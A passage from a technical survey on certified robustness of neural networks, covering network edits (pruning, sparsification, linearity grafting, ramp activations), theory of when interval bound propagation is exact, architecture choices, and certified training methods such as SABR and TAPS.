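| Certified | Smallest weights, NRS loss | 21% of weights | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| Certified | Network slimming | 79% of channels | 59.2% | 47.5% |

The largest gains are 24.5 points after adversarial training and 8.2 points after certified training. (In the abstract, the 8.2 points are listed under standard training, but the results are for certified training.) In the adversarially trained case, clean accuracy falls by 25.5 points and accuracy under attack falls from 68.6% to 49.6%, so the pruned network is less robust but much easier to verify.

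After certified training, pruning also raises clean accuracy. But the unpruned network is a weak baseline, since Shi and colleagues' network reached 52.85% at this radius with IBP alone. Li and colleagues also verified the network from every pruning round and reported the best, which favours pruning because they selected and tested on the same 200 images. At 8/255, the NRS variant gained only 2.2 points.

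Pruning narrows intervals because each weight removed reduces |W|r, but it doesn't always raise τ. In the two-neuron network with b = 1, removing the weights on x₂ makes IBP exact. Removing the weights on x₁ instead lowers τ from 0.5 to 0, because y is then always 2 while IBP returns [1.6, 2.4].

Pruning also helps only up to a point. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports that zeroing small weights in one network greatly improved the provable bound on its error under attack. The bound worsened when the fraction of weights zeroed rose from 0.8 to 0.9, probably because the network had become less robust.

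### Sparsification with a linear program

Pruning by magnitude doesn't consider what each weight does to the predictions. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023), in *VNN*, edit a trained network one layer at a time, starting with the first. For each layer, they minimise the sum of the absolute weights and biases, which tends to make many of them exactly zero. The new weights must meet these conditions on every image in a validation set:

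- Each neuron in the layer stays within a set tolerance of its old value.
- Each neuron in this layer and all later ones stays active or inactive, as before.
- The predicted class stays the same, optionally by a set margin.

Fixing the neurons' states makes every condition linear, so each layer requires one linear program. The problem has no integer variables, although Liu and colleagues describe the method as mixed-integer programming, which would be much harder to solve.

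The method can remove weights even with a tolerance of zero. The MNIST experiments used 200 validation images, while each neuron in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, so many different sets of weights produce the same values on those images. This is also the method's weakness, because the conditions hold only for the validation images, not for the boxes around them or for new images.

Baninajjar and colleagues certified 200 other MNIST images with DeepPoly. With a tolerance of zero, the certified share rose from 22.5% to 75.5% at ε = 0.03 for a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. For eight layers of 200 neurons, it rose from 22.5% to 80% at ε = 0.01, but only from 0% to 3% at ε = 0.03. Clean accuracy stayed in the same range, but with a tolerance of 30%, the accuracy of a deep network fell from above 90% to 80%. On recordings of epileptic seizures, average accuracy fell from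 85.7% to 82.5%.

The gains come partly from greater robustness, not just from tighter bounds. The complete verifier Marabou checked the smallest network on 1,800 combinations of an image and a wrong class. It proved 41 robust before the edit and 1,237 after. For 269 of the newly proved combinations, the original network had a real counterexample.

The edit took 40 seconds for the smallest network and about ten minutes for the largest. Liu and colleagues doubt that the method scales to large networks, and Baninajjar and colleagues report no results on CIFAR-10.

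### Linearity grafting

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Linearity Grafting*, replace ReLUs with lines instead of removing neurons. They start from an adversarially trained network and give each neuron two scores between 0 and 1. The instability score rᵤ is its rank by the number of images on which it is unstable. The significance score rₛ is its rank by the size of its activation's gradient, which indicates how much the network relies on it. They select the neurons with the highest

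γ·rᵤ − rₛ

and lower γ from 2 to 0 in steps as they select more neurons. Early choices therefore favour unstable neurons, and later ones favour unimportant neurons.

Each selected neuron then computes az + b, with its own slope a and intercept b. Chen and colleagues fine-tune the slopes and intercepts together with all the other weights for 100 epochs. In a large CIFAR-10 network, most of the learned slopes lay between 0.1 and 0.3.

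The next table shows the effect of grafting half the neurons. The radius is 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for the other datasets. Certification used α,β-CROWN on the first 1,000 test images, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

| Data and network | Certified | Clean | Under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvBig | 0.1% → 82.3% | 99.3% → 98.7% | 97.1% → 92.7% |
| SVHN, ConvBig | 16.7% → 57.8% | 89.7% → 78.8% | 75.7% → 63.9% |
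| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 37.4% → 50.4% | 80.0% → 74.1% | 62.2% → 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-4B | 0.8% → 38.1% | 76.7% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 1.3% → 39.1% | 84.9% → 62.2% | 68.1% → 47.7% |

Grafting works very well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the small CNN-B has higher clean and certified accuracy than the grafted ConvBig, so starting with a smaller network makes more sense than linearising half of a large one. Grafting 80% of CNN-B's neurons lowered its certified accuracy to 44.4% and its clean accuracy to 61.2%.

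In grafting, the choice of which neurons to replace matters more than the trainable line that replaces them. On ConvBig, selecting neurons by significance alone gave a certified accuracy of 2.1%, while selecting by instability alone gave 38.7%, close to the result with the full selection rule. On CNN-B, replacing the selected ReLUs with zero instead of a trainable line gave 48.4%, two percentage points less than grafting.

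Chen and colleagues also compared grafting with certified training on CNN-B. Grafting had 2.85 points higher certified accuracy and 16 points higher clean accuracy, and took 1.13 hours instead of 16.26. However, the training method dated from 2020, and *CTBENCH* later measured 55.99% certified accuracy for a larger network trained with IBP. A complete verifier produced all these certificates, so they don't show that the intervals are tight.

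### The parameterised ramp activation

IBP training leaves many ReLUs inactive, with a constant output of zero. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021), Lyu, Guo and colleagues give neurons a second way to be constant. Their parameterised ramp is, in its simplest form,

ramp(z) = min(max(z, 0), r)

where training adjusts the bending point r separately for each neuron. Every neuron uses the ramp from the start, so there is no selection step. To keep gradients flowing, the best variants begin with a small slope of 0.01 in place of the flat parts and reduce it to zero during training.

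In the two-neuron network with b = 1, both neurons have inputs in [0.6, 1.4]. With r = 0.6, both output 0.6 throughout this box, so IBP is exact there. Unlike a pruned neuron, a ramp neuron can output 0 around one image and r around another, so it can still help the network tell images apart.

The ramp never decreases, so IBP can apply it to the two ends of an interval. IBP should treat the ramp as a single function, because with the equivalent form ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − r), interval arithmetic gives [−0.2, 1.4] in the example instead of 0.6. A complete verifier may have to consider three linear pieces per neuron instead of two.

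The next table converts Lyu and colleagues' errors to accuracies, with IBP providing the certificates. The ramp's small slope falls to zero during training.

| Training, data and ε | Clean, ReLU | Clean, ramp | Certified, ReLU | Certified, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, MNIST, 0.4 | 97.26% | 97.84% | 85.20% | 89.10% |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.78% | 65.83% | 44.81% | 52.16% |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.57% | 44.72% | 29.19% | 32.74% |
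| CROWN-IBP, MNIST, 0.4 | 97.83% | 97.64% | 87.94% | 89.32% |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.52% | 71.82% | 53.97% | 54.26% |
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.98% | 48.06% | 33.06% | 34.81% |

The ramp raises certified accuracy in every row and lowers clean accuracy in only one, by 0.19 points. Part of the gain may come from the small slope. With IBP training at 8/255, a ReLU with the same slope for negative inputs gave more than half of the improvement, reaching 31.68%. At 2/255, it reached only 46.23%, so the flat top seems to matter more there. Shi and colleagues later reached 34.42% at 8/255 with ordinary ReLUs by keeping more neurons active, so the gains from the two methods may overlap.

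On MNIST, the ramp made each epoch 1.09 times as long with IBP and 1.51 times as long with CROWN-IBP.

### When to edit and what to check

Bias shaping, stable pruning and the ramp are part of training, so they don't help someone who has only a finished network. Sparsification works on a finished network and needs only a few hundred images and a solver. Grafting suits an adversarially trained network that a complete verifier can almost handle, if there is time to fine-tune it. For certification by IBP alone, retraining on the bounds is better.

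Editing a network doesn't help when the proof has to cover the original. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) stresses this limitation and leaves the network unchanged. Its method instead looks for neurons that become stable within the subproblems of a branch-and-bound search.

In principle, a proof for the edited network could also apply to the original if the edit changed the output only slightly. On [−0.4, 0.4], the line 0.5z + 0.1 is within 0.1 of the ReLU, so linearising both neurons changes y by at most 0.2. The edited network's bound is 0.4, so y ≤ 0.6 for the original. CROWN gives the same bound without editing the network, so the edit has no advantage here. Fine-tuning the other weights would change the output further.

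An edited network therefore needs the same tests as a new one. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack should be measured on images that were not used to choose the edit or its strength. Comparing the original and edited networks' predictions image by image is also useful, because average accuracy can stay the same even if the edit introduces new errors in one class. If certified accuracy rises while accuracy under attack falls, as it did with pruning and grafting on CIFAR-10, the edit has made proofs easier by giving up some real robustness. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the application needs the proofs.

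## Choosing an architecture whose interval bounds can be tight

Penalties and edits work on an architecture already chosen, but the choice of architecture also affects how much accuracy a network must give up before its interval bounds become tight. In the extreme case, IBP gives the smallest correct output box for every input box. Mao and colleagues call this property propagation invariance and work out which weights allow it.

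### When IBP is exact

Take two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. The path from input j through hidden neuron k to output i contributes the product (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ. The network is propagation invariant if and only if, for each pair of an input and an output, no two of these products have opposite signs. The proof takes four steps:

1. For one pair, let P be the sum of the positive products and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones.
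2. The exact radius uses |P − N|, and the IBP radius uses P + N.
3. The difference between the two is 2·min(P, N). This is zero only if P or N is zero, so all the non-zero products must have the same sign.
4. In a box where only input j varies, the radius of output i depends on this pair alone. Exactness on every box therefore requires the condition for every pair. If every pair meets it, the two radii agree on every box.

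In the two-neuron network with b = 1, x₂ breaks the condition because its products are 1 and −1. Changing −x₂ to +x₂ in the second neuron makes all the products positive and IBP exact, but the network then computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2 instead of 2x₁ + 2. The IBP interval is [1.2, 2.8] for both networks. The tightness τ rises from 0.5 to 1 only because the true range widens from [1.6, 2.4] to [1.2, 2.8].

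Non-negative weights always meet the condition. Other weights can meet it too, but the choice of signs is still very limited. Any two inputs and two outputs are connected by four paths through each hidden neuron. If none of the weights on these paths is zero, the four path products at a hidden neuron multiply to a positive number, because each weight appears twice. In a propagation-invariant network, each entry of W₂W₁ has the same sign as its path products, so the four corresponding entries also have a positive product, and any three of their signs determine the fourth.

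With d inputs and d outputs, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 signs can be chosen freely. For d = 10, that is 19 out of 100. If two inputs affect one output in opposite directions, they must also do so for every other output. The condition becomes stricter with more layers because more paths have to agree in sign.

Zero weights loosen this restriction. If W₁ is the identity matrix, each input reaches each output along a single path, so no two paths can cancel and W₂ can have any signs. Sparse layers can therefore have exact bounds without restrictions on the signs of their weights.

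### How ReLUs help

A ReLU can cut off values that IBP has included by mistake. Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays at 0. Both of these networks compute it:

- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

The first network adds two ReLUs that share an input. The second applies one ReLU after the other, and the outer one removes the negative values. For x in [0, 2], IBP returns [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second.

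In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) use this effect to prove that, for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates f to within δ and has tight IBP bounds. On every box in the region, the network's IBP interval extends at most δ beyond the range of f on that box. The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a subnetwork for each slice. ReLUs keep each subnetwork's output between zero and the height of the slice, even under IBP. At most two slices can add error at each end of the final interval, so the error at each end is at most δ.

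The function |x| on [−1, 1] is a simple example. Written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), it has an IBP interval of [0, 2], twice as wide as the true range. To slice it, choose a height c = 1/N and compute the part of x that falls in slice k, for k from 0 to N − 1:

s_k(x) = c − ReLU(c − ReLU(x − kc))

Slice k of |x| is then c − ReLU(c − s_k(x) − s_k(−x)), and the slices sum to exactly |x|. On any box, IBP's lower bound is exact and its upper bound is at most c/2 too high. The error arises only when both ends of the box lie partway through the same slice. With two slices, for example, IBP gives [0, 0.5] for inputs in [−0.25, 0.25], where the true maximum is 0.25. Using fifty slices reduces the largest error to 0.01, and each slice requires five ReLUs.

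Baader and colleagues conclude that, for any trained network, there is another that is practically as accurate and that IBP can certify about as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. If training does not find this second network, then in their view either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

### How hard such networks are to build

The required architecture may be far too large. When there are several inputs, the construction covers the region with a grid. Even two cells along each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates would make 2³⁰⁷² cells.

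*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh. Its construction uses fewer neurons, but the number still grows exponentially. The paper also shows that no efficient general method is likely to exist.

Their argument concerns estimating a network's output range to within δ, where the network's inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, the task is trivial, because the answer [0.5, 0.5] is always close enough. For any smaller δ, it is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum output is above 1/2 + δ if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula, and at most 1/2 − δ if none does. An estimate of the range would therefore be enough to tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

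If any network could be quickly converted into one of moderate size with nearly exact IBP bounds, a single IBP pass would estimate its range, and every problem in NP could be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible. The difficulty remains even if the original network is already robust.

The theorem is a worst-case result about reproducing a given function. A classifier needs useful bounds only around realistic images, and training can produce a different function that suits IBP. The theorem therefore doesn't show that certified training must fail on images.

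### Functions for which IBP is never exact

No ReLU network that computes |x| has exact IBP bounds on every box. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this and apply it to a dataset of three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, so the classifier's output should be negative at −2 and 2 and positive at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at each point for every radius below 1. A network with one hidden layer can achieve this, but IBP cannot prove it for all these radii on a ReLU network of any size or shape.

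Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. Mirman and colleagues' main theorem is that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the IBP bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. The IBP bounds for some radius below 1 around the middle point would therefore include 0, and the proof would fail there.

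The reason is easiest to see where the network adds two neurons. If their values are 3 and −3 at one end point and 1 and −1 at the other, both sums are 0. The midpoints of the two ranges, 2 and −2, also sum to 0. IBP treats the neurons as independent, so its bounds include the pair 2 and −2 before the input interval reaches either end point.

The sliced version of |x| shows how this is consistent with the universality theorem. The function 1 − |x| classifies all three points correctly. With slices of height 0.02, IBP certifies all three points at every radius below 0.99, but fails at the middle point at radii of 0.99 and above. Thinner slices bring this limit closer to 1, but no finite number of slices makes it reach 1.

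The example casts doubt on Mirman and colleagues' suggestion that their result explains the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The impossibility arises only as the box approaches the decision boundary, while image benchmarks use a fixed radius. A classifier that keeps a margin at that radius can still have an IBP proof, although the network may have to be very large.

Their result for networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive, because it applies even when there is a margin. If points lie 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and robustness is required only up to a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points for α = 0.5. The function must change direction between points, and each change needs neurons with new slopes. Many of these neurons stay active up to one end of the line. Their slopes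 largely cancel in the output, but IBP adds up the absolute values, so the interval at that end becomes too wide. A second hidden layer can clip these values, as in the earlier examples.

### Exactness under tighter relaxations

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) later examined which functions other methods can bound exactly. It considered continuous functions made of linear pieces, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. For each method and class of one-variable functions, the table shows whether every function in the class has some network that the method bounds exactly on every box. The triangle relaxation uses both linear lower bounds of the ReLU (slopes 0 and 1) at once, while DeepPoly uses one of them.

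| Method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No |
| DeepPoly | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tighter methods also give exact bounds for more of the networks that compute a given function. For x in [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation gives the exact range of |x| for both ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and 2ReLU(x) − x. DeepPoly with a lower slope of 0 is exact for the first but returns [−1, 1] for the second. For a convex function with many pieces, the triangle relaxation is exact for exponentially more networks of this simple form. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tight relaxations could therefore find better networks, if the optimisation problems described earlier can be overcome.

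With more than one input, the advantage is smaller. No finite ReLU network makes the triangle relaxation exact for max(x, y) on every box, even though max is convex and monotone. For example, the network y + ReLU(x − y) computes max(x, y), which has a true maximum of 1 when both inputs lie in [0, 1], but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The same limit applies to every method that relaxes neurons one at a time, including CROWN and IBP.

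These limits apply when the error must be exactly zero. The universality theorem allows a small error and lets the network grow as that error shrinks, so it also holds for max(x, y) and |x|. Wang and colleagues' theorem is about the time needed to construct the network, not whether it exists. None of these results gives the network size needed for a particular image dataset, so the architecture has to be chosen by experiment.

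### Width and depth

Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. To see how well each network fit the data despite the pressure for tight bounds, they measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although the greater capacity of deeper networks should have raised it. Tightness after training dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose again. They attribute this to the stronger regularisation that deeper networks need to keep the bounds usable, which reduces accuracy.

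As the width of the seven-layer network CNN7 increased from half to 16 times its standard value, the certified share of training images kept rising, though by less with each increase, and tightness fell only gradually. This agrees with the theory for untrained networks, where depth lowers tightness much faster than width does.

The gains on test images are small. The next table shows how certified accuracy, measured with a complete verifier, changed when Mao and colleagues widened CNN7.

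| Data and ε | Width | IBP training | SABR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4× | 98.10% → 98.23% | 98.20% → 98.32% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4× | 93.26% → 93.35% | 93.38% → 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2× | 55.85% → 56.18% | 62.84% → 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2× | 34.17% → 33.98% | 34.12% → 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2× | 19.46% → 19.92% | 21.21% → 21.36% |

The largest gain was for IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, from 60.87% to 62.03%. Mao and colleagues write that greater width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but in their figures it fell by 0.19 points for IBP training at 8/255. They also point out that the gains are about as large as those from several years of progress in training methods. However, doubling the width of a convolutional layer and the one before it roughly quadruples the number of weights in that layer, so each gain requires much more computation.

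A theorem about compressing data helps explain why narrow layers widen IBP boxes. Suppose that images with d pixels all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. A linear layer with k neurons can then compress them, and a second layer can restore every image perfectly. But if the subspace has a random orientation and d is large, the IBP box around the restored image is on average about 2k/π times as wide as the input box. For k = 100, that is a factor of about 64, while the smallest correct box is about eight times as wide as the input box, so IBP causes only part of the growth. With d neurons, the layers can copy the pixels, and the box keeps its size.

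A layer can therefore be wide enough for individual images but too narrow for boxes. The theorem covers linear reconstruction rather than classification, so the training experiments are the better guide for image classifiers. They support using about seven layers and putting any spare computing power into width.

### Monotone and mixed-monotone networks

Another option is to build the sign condition into the architecture. A ReLU network whose weights are all non-negative is monotone, so raising an input never lowers an output. IBP is exact for each output of such a network, even when neurons are unstable. Each neuron's upper bound depends only on upper bounds in the previous layer, so the final upper bound is the network's actual output at the upper corner of the input box. Likewise, the final lower bound is its output at the lower corner.

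Few useful functions are monotone in every input. In October 2026, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification without Set Propagation*, proposed using the difference between two monotone networks, f = g − h. For inputs between a lower corner l and an upper corner u, the output lies in

[g(l) − h(u), g(u) − h(l)]

Computing this interval takes two forward passes through the network. IBP would return the same interval because it is exact for g and h separately. Only the final subtraction can lose precision, so the error doesn't compound from layer to layer.

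The loss at that step depends on how the function is split into g and h. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| for x in [0, 2], whose true range is [0, 1].

| g(x) | h(x) | Interval for f |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2·max(x − 1, 0) | [−2, 2] |
| min(x, 1) | max(x − 1, 0) | [−1, 1] |

They prove that the interval can never be narrower than the function's total variation, which for one input is the sum of all its rises and falls. Here f rises by 1 and falls by 1, so the second choice is the best possible, even though its interval is twice as wide as the true range. For functions that oscillate, the total variation can exceed the width of the true range by much more. Over five full periods, sin(x) has a range of width 2 but a total variation of 20.

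Adding the interval's width to the prediction loss trains the network to produce narrower intervals. Each training step then needs three forward passes. In tests on regression problems and simulated dynamical systems, this brought the width to within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum. Computing the interval was orders of magnitude faster than with CROWN or α-CROWN. On deep networks, the interval was also tighter than CROWN's and only 5.1% wider than α-CROWN's.

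Fingerhut and colleagues report no loss of accuracy from this training, but the architecture itself lowers accuracy slightly. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains, and the mixed-monotone networks scored lower than ordinary ones in six of seven comparisons. For a three-layer network modelling a pendulum, R² fell from 0.994 to 0.988, so the unexplained share about doubled. The tests did not include image classifiers, whose logits may rise and fall many times within a box.

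Non-negative weights also simplify the choice of linear relaxation for sigmoid-like activations. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that none of three existing rules for choosing the bounding lines was best on all 20 networks they tested. They prove that when the weights are non-negative, the lines that give each neuron the tightest interval also give the tightest result for the whole network. They say such networks have proved suitable for malware and spam detection.

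### Matching the type of bound to a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a stored state at each step. Because each update applies the same kind of layer to the previous state, wrapping errors can grow with the length of the sequence. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (November 2026) studied which architectures avoid this growth. Whether an architecture avoids it depends on how it computes the new state from the old one.

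| Update of the state | Examples | Effect on boxes over time |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies each value by its own factor between 0 and 1 | Mamba, minGRU | The update adds no wrapping error |
| Rotates pairs of values while shrinking them | Complex-valued S4D | Boxes can grow without limit |
| Uses gates that depend on the state | LSTM, GRU | Boxes can grow while the true range shrinks |

The first result takes the bounds on the factors and on the new input at each step as given, but IBP can still lose precision in computing them. In the second type, an update might rotate the state by 45 degrees and shrink it to 0.85 times its length. The effect of any earlier change then dies away, but the box becomes 1.2 times as wide at each step. Disks avoid this problem because they keep their shape when rotated. With fixed factors and one real input per step, the disk's radius is at most π/2 times that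 of the smallest disk with the same centre that contains all reachable states.

Xie and Alanwar tested these predictions on small two-layer networks that classify film reviews, and fixed the success criteria beforehand. They placed up to 4,096 words of neutral text before each review and allowed a tiny change to every word's numerical representation. For each network, they compared the drop in IBP's lower bound on the classification margin with the drop expected from the network's true sensitivity.

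- **Separate factors.** In ten networks, the median ratio changed only by factors of 0.69 to 1.06 as the added text grew from 256 to 4,096 words. However, the ratio itself was between 508 and 178,000. Certified training reduced it to about 2.
- **Rotation.** With boxes, the ratio was already about 10⁶⁵ without any added text. With disks, the same networks had ratios of 5,200 to 6,200 at every length.
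- **Gates.** Xie and Alanwar changed a single word and moved it away from the end of the text. Within 16 steps, the radius that boxes could certify fell to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value or less. From 128 steps on, boxes certified nothing. Zonotopes worked over longer distances, but not as far as predicted.

An architecture with separate factors therefore stops the error from growing over time, but tight bounds at each step still require certified training. In one experiment where the permitted changes were synonym substitutions, Xie and Alanwar trained minGRU-type networks with a bound that covers any number of repetitions of the added text. The networks reached 83.7% clean accuracy and were certified on 72.2% of the reviews. With the same training, Mamba fell below 78% clean accuracy in two of three runs, so a suitable state update did not guarantee a good balance between accuracy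 and certification.

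## Propagating smaller boxes and mixing bounds with attacks

A suitable architecture reduces the accuracy a network loses when training tightens its interval bounds, but image classifiers still lose some. The leading certified training methods since 2022 therefore accept looser bounds. They combine IBP with adversarial attacks during training, then use a complete verifier to prove robustness. This can work because training on the full box often restricts a network more than robustness requires. For CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 67.93% with IBP training and 79.24% with SABR, which propagates smaller boxes. SABR also raised certified accuracy by about seven percentage points.

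### Why the full box restricts a network too much

*Certified Training*, which introduced SABR, points out that the verified loss depends mostly on the largest IBP upper bound on a logit difference y_i − y_t. If this bound is positive, the loss exceeds it by at most ln n, where n is the number of classes. Training can reduce the bound by lowering the interval's centre, which improves accuracy, or by shrinking its radius, which makes the network less sensitive to its input. When IBP overstates the radius, the loss penalises the network for sensitivity it doesn't have.

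The cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the clean loss measures how closely the two goals align. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at 2/255, the average similarity was 0.56. For a network trained with SABR, it was 0.81.

Shrinking the input box reduces the radius of boxes in later layers more than proportionally, because trained networks have more inactive neurons than active ones. Suppose a layer has one neuron centred at 1 before the ReLU and three centred at −1. With a radius of 1.2, the first neuron's interval has width 2.2 after the ReLU and the others have width 0.2 each, for a total of 2.8. With a radius of 0.6, the widths are 1.2 and 0, so the total falls by more than half, to 1.2. *Certified Training* proves this for the average radius after a ReLU layer whenever the centres tend to be negative, and the effect compounds over layers.

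### SABR: a small box around a bad point

SABR stands for "small adversarial bounding regions". Its loss depends on the subselection ratio λ, which lies between 0 and 1. For each training image x:

1. Run a PGD attack over the full box to find a point x* with a high loss.
2. Move each coordinate of x* to the nearest value within (1 − λ)ε of the same coordinate of x. The result, x′, is the centre of the small box.
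3. Propagate the box of radius λε around x′ with IBP.
4. Compute the verified loss from the resulting upper bounds.

The second step keeps the small box inside the full one. With λ = 1, x′ equals x and the method is ordinary IBP training. With λ = 0, the box is the single point x* and the method is adversarial training.

Propagating a smaller box gives a tighter bound for the two-neuron network with b = 0. Its inputs lie in [−0.2, 0.2], its true maximum is 0.4, and IBP on the full box gives 0.8. If λ = 0.25 and the attack finds (0.2, 0), where y = 0.4, the centre moves to (0.15, 0), and the small box has x₁ in [0.1, 0.2] and x₂ in [−0.05, 0.05]. On this box, both neurons lie in [0.05, 0.25], so they are stable and y ≤ 0.5. The error falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

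In the same network, an attack that starts at (−0.1, 0) can't move, because both neurons are inactive there and the gradient is zero. IBP gives y ≤ 0 on the small box around this point, which is correct for that box but false for the full one. The SABR loss is therefore not a sound bound on the worst-case loss.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.9% of the SABR-trained network's neurons were active on unperturbed images, compared with 26.2% after IBP training and 36.5% after PGD training. Over the full box, IBP classified 3.67% of the SABR-trained network's neurons as unstable, about three times the share after IBP training but far below the share after PGD training.

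### How far to shrink the box

Mao and colleagues varied λ for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. As they lowered λ from 1, tightness dropped sharply, and both clean and certified accuracy rose until tightness fell below 0.5 at λ = 0.4. A network can therefore lose more than half of its possible tightness and still gain certified accuracy, if it is certified with a complete verifier.

The value 0.4 is not a general optimum. The SABR network in the gradient comparison, also for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, used λ = 0.05.

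Mao and colleagues also trained a small network at many values of ε and three values of λ. Tightness depended mainly on the radius of the propagated box, λε, and much less on ε itself. For example, λ = 0.4 at ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.1 at ε = 8/255 both propagate a box of radius 0.8/255, so they should give similar tightness. Changing ε while keeping λ fixed therefore also changes how strongly training tightens the bounds.

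The smallest useful box size depends on the verifier. *Certified Training* tested networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. At λ = 1, IBP, DeepPoly and a complete verifier certified nearly the same number of images. As λ fell, accuracy rose, but only the complete verifier certified more images. The number certified dropped with both IBP and DeepPoly, though more slowly with DeepPoly. The differences were larger for narrower networks, which IBP restricts more.

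### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

SABR shrinks the box at the input, but interval errors still build up through every layer. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, use IBP only for the first layers. Their method, TAPS, divides the network into two parts. IBP propagates the full input box through the first part, which gives a box [l, u] of hidden values. An attack then searches this box for values z that make the second part fail. The loss is

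L_TAPS = ln(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(max_z (y_i(z) − y_t(z))))

where the attack estimates a separate maximum for each wrong class i.

For example, suppose the first part ends in a single value x with IBP bounds [0, 2], and the second part computes 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). IBP gives an upper bound of 2 for the output, while an attack on x finds the true maximum over [0, 2], which is 1. The second part needs at least one ReLU layer for the attack to help. If the second part is a single linear layer, IBP already finds the exact maximum over [l, u], and TAPS is the same as IBP training.

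The errors of the two parts have opposite signs. The hidden box contains values that no image produces, so an attack on it can overestimate the worst-case loss. But the attack can also miss the worst value in the box and underestimate the loss. On a small MNIST network, SABR's average error in estimating the worst-case loss was a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was a fifth of SABR's.

Training also has to adjust the weights of the first part, which affect z only through the bounds l and u. An attack has no natural derivative with respect to these bounds, so TAPS assigns one to each hidden value:

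∂z/∂l = max(0, 1 − (z − l)/(c(u − l))), with c = 0.5

The derivative with respect to the lower bound is 1 when z equals that bound, 0.5 when z is a quarter of the way to the upper bound u, and 0 from the midpoint upwards. The derivative with respect to u mirrors this. COLT also attacks hidden values, but it has no such gradient link between the attack and the bounds. Its layer-by-layer training takes almost two days for a four-layer network, and the early layers are never trained to give tight bounds.

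The full training loss multiplies L_TAPS by the IBP loss, so the product is low when either is low. A weight w, 5 by default, sets how much the TAPS gradient counts relative to the IBP gradient.

STAPS combines the two ideas by starting TAPS from SABR's small box. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it certified 22.16% of the images, compared with 20.82% for TAPS and 20.46% for SABR. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it certified 34.65%, slightly less than either method alone.

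### Three ways to mix the losses

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* replaces these constructions with simple formulas. Let a_i be the difference y_i − y_t at the image that an attack finds, and let u_i be the IBP upper bound on this difference over the full box. L_adv and L_ver are the adversarial and verified losses. A weight α between 0 and 1 mixes them in one of three ways:

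- **CC-IBP** mixes the logit differences: L = ln(1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp((1 − α)a_i + αu_i))
- **MTL-IBP** mixes the losses: L = (1 − α)L_adv + αL_ver
- **Exp-IBP** mixes the logarithms of the losses: L = L_adv^(1−α) · L_ver^α

All three equal the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the verified loss at α = 1, and rise continuously in between. The paper calls a loss with these properties expressive. SABR is expressive too, with λ in the role of α.

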